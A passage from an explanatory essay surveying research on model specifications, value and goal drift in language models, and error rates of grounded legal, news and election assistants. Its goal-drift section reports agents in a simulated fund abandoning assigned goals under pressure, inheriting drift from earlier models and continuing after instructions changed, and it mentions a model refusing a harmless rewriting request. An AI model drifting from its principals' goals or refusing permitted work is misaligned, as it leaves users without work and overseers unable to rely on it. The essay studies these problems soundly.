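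Anthropic's 2026 constitution says that clear rules are easier to predict and evaluate but "fail to anticipate every situation". It generally favors relying on the model's judgment, accepting some unpredictability in return for flexibility. Lenat's example of doctors and lying patients supports the same objection to rigid rules. His remedy was to add more knowledge as rules, whereas Anthropic relies on a model that can weigh considerations nobody wrote down.

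### Where a specification contradicts itself

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations that model specs handle badly. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Other versions of each request favoured one value or the other.

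Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios produced marked disagreement across most of the models.

Models from different companies have different specifications, so disagreement between them is not evidence that any one specification is faulty. The more useful part of the study concerns five OpenAI models that shared a specification, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the only detailed one publicly available when they wrote. Three judge models read the specification and decided by majority whether each answer complied. The study flagged an answer if the judges found it non-compliant or could not tell.

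| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full set | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those that divided all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those that divided OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because when five models give very different answers and the judges flag them all, there may be no compliant answer. In one such case, a user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Refusing went against the instruction to assume good intentions, and answering went against the safety rules. However, five models can also fail together because they share a fault. The scenarios were also designed to be difficult, so these percentages don't show what happens in ordinary conversations.

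The judges themselves had trouble interpreting the specification. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Two judges disagreed about the refusal, each with support in the text. One approved because the specification lets a model push back against requests that harm the user's own interests, and the other objected because the specification lets users transform material that belongs to them.

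In some scenarios, the models answered differently even though every answer passed the compliance check. When asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused. A later model could switch from one behaviour to the other without breaking any written rule, so a compliance check would miss the change.

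### Values that shift during training

To find out when a model acquires its values, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested models repeatedly while training them. They used four small open models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, and 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. The measure of drift is a subtraction:

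```
drift = average probability of a stance after training − before training
```

The first stage after basic training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. Values changed early in this stage, sometimes by a lot. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older chatbot, its neutral score on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, it became more supportive of immigration, by 0.15.

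Of the material on immigration, 72% of WildChat's was neutral and 67% of Alpaca's was supportive. The models learned these stances along with the ability to follow instructions, even though neither dataset had been chosen to teach a view on immigration. A dataset meant for another purpose could therefore weaken the effect of a carefully written constitution.

The next stage is preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of answers that someone has marked as better and worse. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it changes values very little with the usual datasets. But on climate change, two of the three methods they tried raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, more than Alpaca had shifted the Llama model on immigration. The comparison is loose because the topics differ, but a change of 0.27 is hard to call minimal.

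Their explanation for the smaller changes is more convincing. In the usual datasets, the better and worse answers differ mainly in style and length and hardly at all in values, so the model learns little about values from them. The researchers then had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supporting answers counted as better, training on these pairs with DPO, a common method, raised support for immigration by 0.53. Training with PPO, another common method, barely changed it, because PPO penalises the model for straying from its starting point. So the same preferences can change a model's values a lot or very little, depending on the algorithm.

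None of these models was trained on a constitution, so the study doesn't show whether that would have kept their values stable. The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters. However, Bhatia and colleagues mention a 2026 post by Josh Engels and others that found a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, which suggests that fine-tuning also matters in larger models.

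### Goals that slip during a task

A model's conduct can change during a task even though its weights don't. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The models then received news stories about rival funds doing well and emails from unhappy stakeholders, which pushed them towards profit without ordering a change of goal. In other runs, the goal was profit and the pressure was towards lower emissions.

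The drift score is the difference between the shares of the budget that a model invests in suitable stocks with and without pressure. If a model invests 80% in low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2.

All four models drifted when given a plain statement of the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the models that this was their one and only goal and that they should ignore the other consideration completely reduced drift significantly in every case. This is decent evidence that the wording of a written norm matters. It also suggests that part of the "drift" came from a reasonable reading of the plain statement, since someone told to maximise profits might still think that emissions matter.

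The models struggled more when they had to switch goals. In some runs, their instructions were to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after the longest phases it sometimes failed to sell all the ones it already had. Across the models, failing to sell was a bigger problem than buying the wrong stocks.

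Arike and colleagues tested whether models drift because the goal is too far back in the text. When they replaced the first phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They take this as evidence, though only suggestive, that models copy the pattern of their earlier behavior.

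*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These showed practically no drift over 30 rounds under the original pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many continued in the same direction. Several identified the right goal but still failed to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. All of these models now have successors, and drift under the original pressure disappeared within about a year, so inherited drift may be disappearing too.

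Models' ability to rank instructions did not explain which of them resisted drift. When a user's message contradicted the original instructions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the original instructions every time. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, yet it readily inherited drift from GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user, but they resisted drift better than Qwen in several of the other tests. A builder therefore can't infer from a model's obedience in a short test that it will resist drift in a long one.

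These experiments test goals that a prompt assigns, which may behave differently from values that a model learned in training. The two can even conflict. Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency room where the model was instructed to put insured patients first but faced pressure to treat the sickest first. A model that drifts from those instructions is arguably following better values than they contain.

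### Reading and revising written norms

The strongest argument for explicit norms is that people can read them. Zhang and colleagues could trace conflicts to particular sentences because OpenAI had published them. An editor can rewrite a passage, keep the old version on file, and run the same scenarios again to see whether the judges agree more often. By contrast, nobody wrote down that the model trained on WildChat should be neutral about immigration, and researchers had to measure repeatedly to discover that it was.

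Changing a model's written instructions does not guarantee that its behavior will change. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed the original instructions to call for low emissions and let the models continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting. A company that changes a policy while its agents are halfway through a job would be wise to restart them, or at least to check that they are following the new policy.

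Written norms also preserve the outlook of whoever wrote them. Delphi's crowd workers passed on their prejudices through moral judgments, as ConceptNet's volunteers had through statements of fact. A constitution has far fewer authors than the Norm Bank had judges, so its biases may be easier to identify, but fewer people had a chance to object to them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* argues that a constitution favouring judgment over rules should in principle cope better as social norms change. However, two models, or one model on two days, may judge the same case differently, and it will not be possible to tell from the text which has drifted.

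### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to compare a symbolic norm base with written principles alone. *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes both approaches side by side but does not test them. The trading simulation would suit such a test. One group of agents would get the norms as sentences in the prompt. A second group would get the same sentences, plus an engine that stores the norms as rules and checks every trade before it goes through.

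The researchers would have to count attempted trades separately from completed ones. An engine that blocks all purchases of high-emission stocks will reduce completed purchases to zero as long as its list of companies is right, even if the model tries to buy them every quarter. Blocking the trades is useful, but it would not make the model's values steadier. They might even become less steady if the model learned to rely on the engine to enforce the norm.

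A ban on purchases would also not cover the most common failure in the original study, which was not selling. To address that failure, the engine needs an obligation with a deadline, such as selling all high-emission stocks by the end of the next quarter, and some way to act when the deadline passes. The researchers should also record how often the engine blocks a trade that the people who wrote the norm would have welcomed, such as buying shares in a coal company that is closing its mines to build wind farms.

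## What happens in products that ground their answers

Many people already use products that look up sources before they answer. These sources go out of date and contradict one another, and nobody has made sure that they contain the answer, as the designers of many benchmarks do. A few services, such as Amazon's checks, use formal rules, but most of the products that outsiders have tested draw on ordinary text, so the evidence is mainly about grounding in documents.

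### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, added AI assistants to their databases in late 2023 and early 2024. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence for its claim.

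In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these assistants and to GPT-4, which received no documents (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). The questions ranged from bar exam problems to recent changes in the law, and 22 of them contained a false premise. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not keep only the ones the assistants failed, and they graded the answers by hand.

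They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the assistant declined to answer or answered correctly without citing anything. The last column below is calculated from the published rates, excluding incomplete responses.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
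|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three grounded products, so grounding probably helped. But the two Thomson Reuters assistants answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

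Ask Practical Law AI had the most carefully curated source, a collection of about 90,000 documents that more than 650 lawyers write and edit. The collection is much narrower than a full database of cases and statutes, which explains why so many answers were incomplete. Curation also didn't prevent the assistant from misreading its sources. For example, one answer gave "undue burden" as the test courts still apply to abortion laws, although the Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2022. All three articles it cited discuss that decision, and one mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

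The companies' claims depended on what they meant by a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's sense, but the answer was false. When LexisNexis released a new version later that year, it said its promise was "not perfection", only that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to its Westlaw assistant three times, then granted it after they published their first results.

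These figures are from 2024. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as the advertising suggested. They did not try to estimate how often a lawyer would encounter one in everyday work.

### When the answer key is wrong

Newer features in both companies' products compare the law across all 50 states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested these features with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Lexis+ AI got 64% right and Westlaw's tool got 58%. Answering yes every time would have scored about 50%.

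Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions it should have, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29%, and it changed its answer to 12 of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50. Westlaw's tool may have been at a disadvantage, because it accepted only 300 characters and the researchers had to cut most of the background from their questions.

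A research tool called STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped develop, scored 83%. It splits each state's code into provisions and attaches the definitions and cross-references that a reader would need. The answer key was a survey that Department of Labor attorneys spend more than six months compiling by hand each year. Afane and colleagues looked up 181 provisions that STARA had reported but that were not in the survey, and found that 135 were real. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92%.

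The answer key was corrected only for STARA, so its 92% isn't comparable with the other tools' scores. But in a sample covering three questions, only five of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives turned out to be correct, so a full correction would probably have helped Westlaw much less than it helped STARA.

The survey lacked nine provisions for Michigan alone, out of 31 questions, even though it is close to an ideal curated source: experts write it for a narrow subject and revise it every year. A builder who treated the survey as complete and checked a chatbot's answers against it would reject correct statements about all nine provisions. People found the gaps only because STARA cited the statute behind each of its answers, which let them check those answers.

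Some errors reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker's total also rises when more lawyers use AI or more judges check citations, so it is not an error rate. In October a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Afane and colleagues note that most incidents reported by the time they wrote involved general chatbots rather than legal research tools.

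### Assistants answering questions about the news

In May and June 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated 2,709 answers (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

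They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited source did not support and answers with no source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three ranged from 15% to 24%. When asked about a gesture by Elon Musk, Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as fact and linked to a newspaper's video that contained none of the information in the answer.

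The assistants did better on stable facts. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, a number that kept changing. Across a slightly larger set of 3,113 questions, the assistants refused to answer only 17.

The broadcasters had a stake in the results, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The prompts also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made good sourcing harder. These products have also changed a great deal since the test. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in an earlier test to 37% in this one.

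### Voting rules that had changed

In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots with web search about voting in ten states in that year's American midterm elections (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Of the answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, mostly because more answers left out necessary details.

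A court ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania could not disqualify a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope was wrong or missing. All six chatbots gave the old rule in English, Spanish or both. Five of the six also gave the wrong deadline for Arizona voters to fix a problem with their signature: five business days after the election, when the law for 2026 allowed five calendar days. When nearly every model makes the same mistake, the likely cause is that the current rule is hard to find online.

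Other errors depended on whether the question asked about a detail directly. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about the digits, 10 of 12 answers explained this. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained what happens if a voter leaves them out.

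The chatbots also differed widely. In English, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark ranged from 66% down to 61%. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, so the small differences mean little. They reached every model except Meta's through a developer interface, which may lack safeguards that the consumer versions have.

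Other election tests found very different error rates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in about 7% of Google's answers and 8% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and in none in early 2026. But Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Anthropic responded that it would welcome a chance to review the study's data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

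Much of the spread probably comes from which questions each group asked and what it counted as an error. States United asked common questions, such as when the primary was, and did not count omissions as errors. ChatGPT left out candidates in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor, and these still counted as accurate. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their states partly because the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes outdated answers more likely. So none of these figures measures how often chatbots are wrong about elections in general.

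In early February, partway through the second round of testing, Google began to replace its written answers to election questions with lists of links. This removed the risk of a misleading summary but left voters to decide which of nearly ten links to trust.

### Four ways a grounded answer goes wrong

A single error rate combines failures that need different repairs.

| Fault | Example | Likely repair |
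|---|---|---|
| Missing source | A chatbot answers a question about voting without searching | Require a search, or decline |
| Stale source | Chatbots said that a witness to a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a registered voter in the state or a notary, a rule that changed in 2024 | Update or remove old pages |
| Wrong source | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated idea | Improve the search |
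| Right source misread | Westlaw's assistant credited a court with a position that the court had only described the defendant as taking | Compare the claim with the passage |

In the voting test by de la Fuente and colleagues, only about a third of the answers without citations were complete. This is the closest thing to a comparison with an ungrounded system in these election tests, and it suggests that looking things up helps a great deal. But the chatbots decided when to search and may have done so more for some kinds of questions than others, so we can't attribute the gap to search alone.

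Statute books keep some expired rules because they still apply to old claims, so deleting them would be wrong. Indiana's code, for example, contains a method of calculating benefits for claims filed before July 2012. STARA reported the method along with that date, but Afane and colleagues marked the answer as a reasoning error. The question had not specified whether expired rules counted. A knowledge base could store the dates when each rule starts and stops applying, but someone would have to enter them.

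Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer from the legal assistants with its list of source documents and judged what had contributed to the error. An error can have more than one cause, so the columns can add up to more than 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
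| The source did not apply (wrong place, wrong court or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly about what it had | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's assistant often had useful documents and drew the wrong conclusion from them, so giving it more documents would have helped less. These are informed guesses, because the researchers could see which documents the assistants had retrieved but not which passages reached the model.

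Lawyers may find a misread source harder to catch than an invented one, because a search for an invented case returns nothing, while checking a real case requires reading it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools often cite cases "that do not stand for the principles" attributed to them. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, court and time. A program that only confirms that a citation exists would miss most of these errors.

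Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and its assistant repeatedly stated rules from such cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product wrote the statement first and then suppressed the flagged citation. If so, this safeguard made checking harder, because it removed the link that would have warned the lawyer.

### Who keeps the sources current

Some products now draw on data that an organization curates. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to use voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works starting in autumn 2026, along with vote counts from the Associated Press on election night. Registration deadlines, like tax rates, are well suited to curation. De la Fuente and colleagues collected answers in June, before the arrangement was due to start, so their results don't show whether it helps.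 Testing that would require asking the same questions with and without the supplied data.

Google's Data Commons offers something similar for statistics, letting language models query combined figures from census bureaus, United Nations agencies and other public bodies. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German charity that develops Wikidata, runs a service that lets models search Wikidata's entries by meaning. Both services make facts easier to look up, but they depend on others to keep those facts right. Google pays to run Data Commons, while public bodies produce most of the statistics. Wikidata relies on donations and on volunteers who edit the entries.

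Companies also build graphs for their own use. KGC's *Grounding LLMs in Domain Knowledge* (2026), a conference talk summary, describes a system that writes inspection criteria for industrial equipment. Its builders found that a model working alone invented values. They therefore built a graph linking types of equipment to their known failures and inspection requirements, and had the model fill in a fixed structure instead of writing freely. They report significantly fewer hallucinations but give no figures. As with most accounts of Cyc's customers, the only evidence comes from people who worked on the system.

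The election tests show that much of the upkeep falls on people outside the AI companies. Government sites supplied 60% of the citations in the chatbots' answers to ordinary voting questions. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore advise election officials to check their websites for outdated pages and old PDFs, and to regularly test chatbots with questions voters are likely to ask. County offices now maintain their websites for chatbots as well as local residents, usually without being paid for the extra work.

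This problem is harder for publishers because many depend on readers visiting their sites. The EBU cites a *Financial Times* statement that search traffic had fallen by 25% to 30%, and suggests that assistants and AI summaries may be part of the reason. If people read the summary instead of the article, the newsroom loses some of the income that pays for corrections and updates, which the assistant's later answers also depend on.
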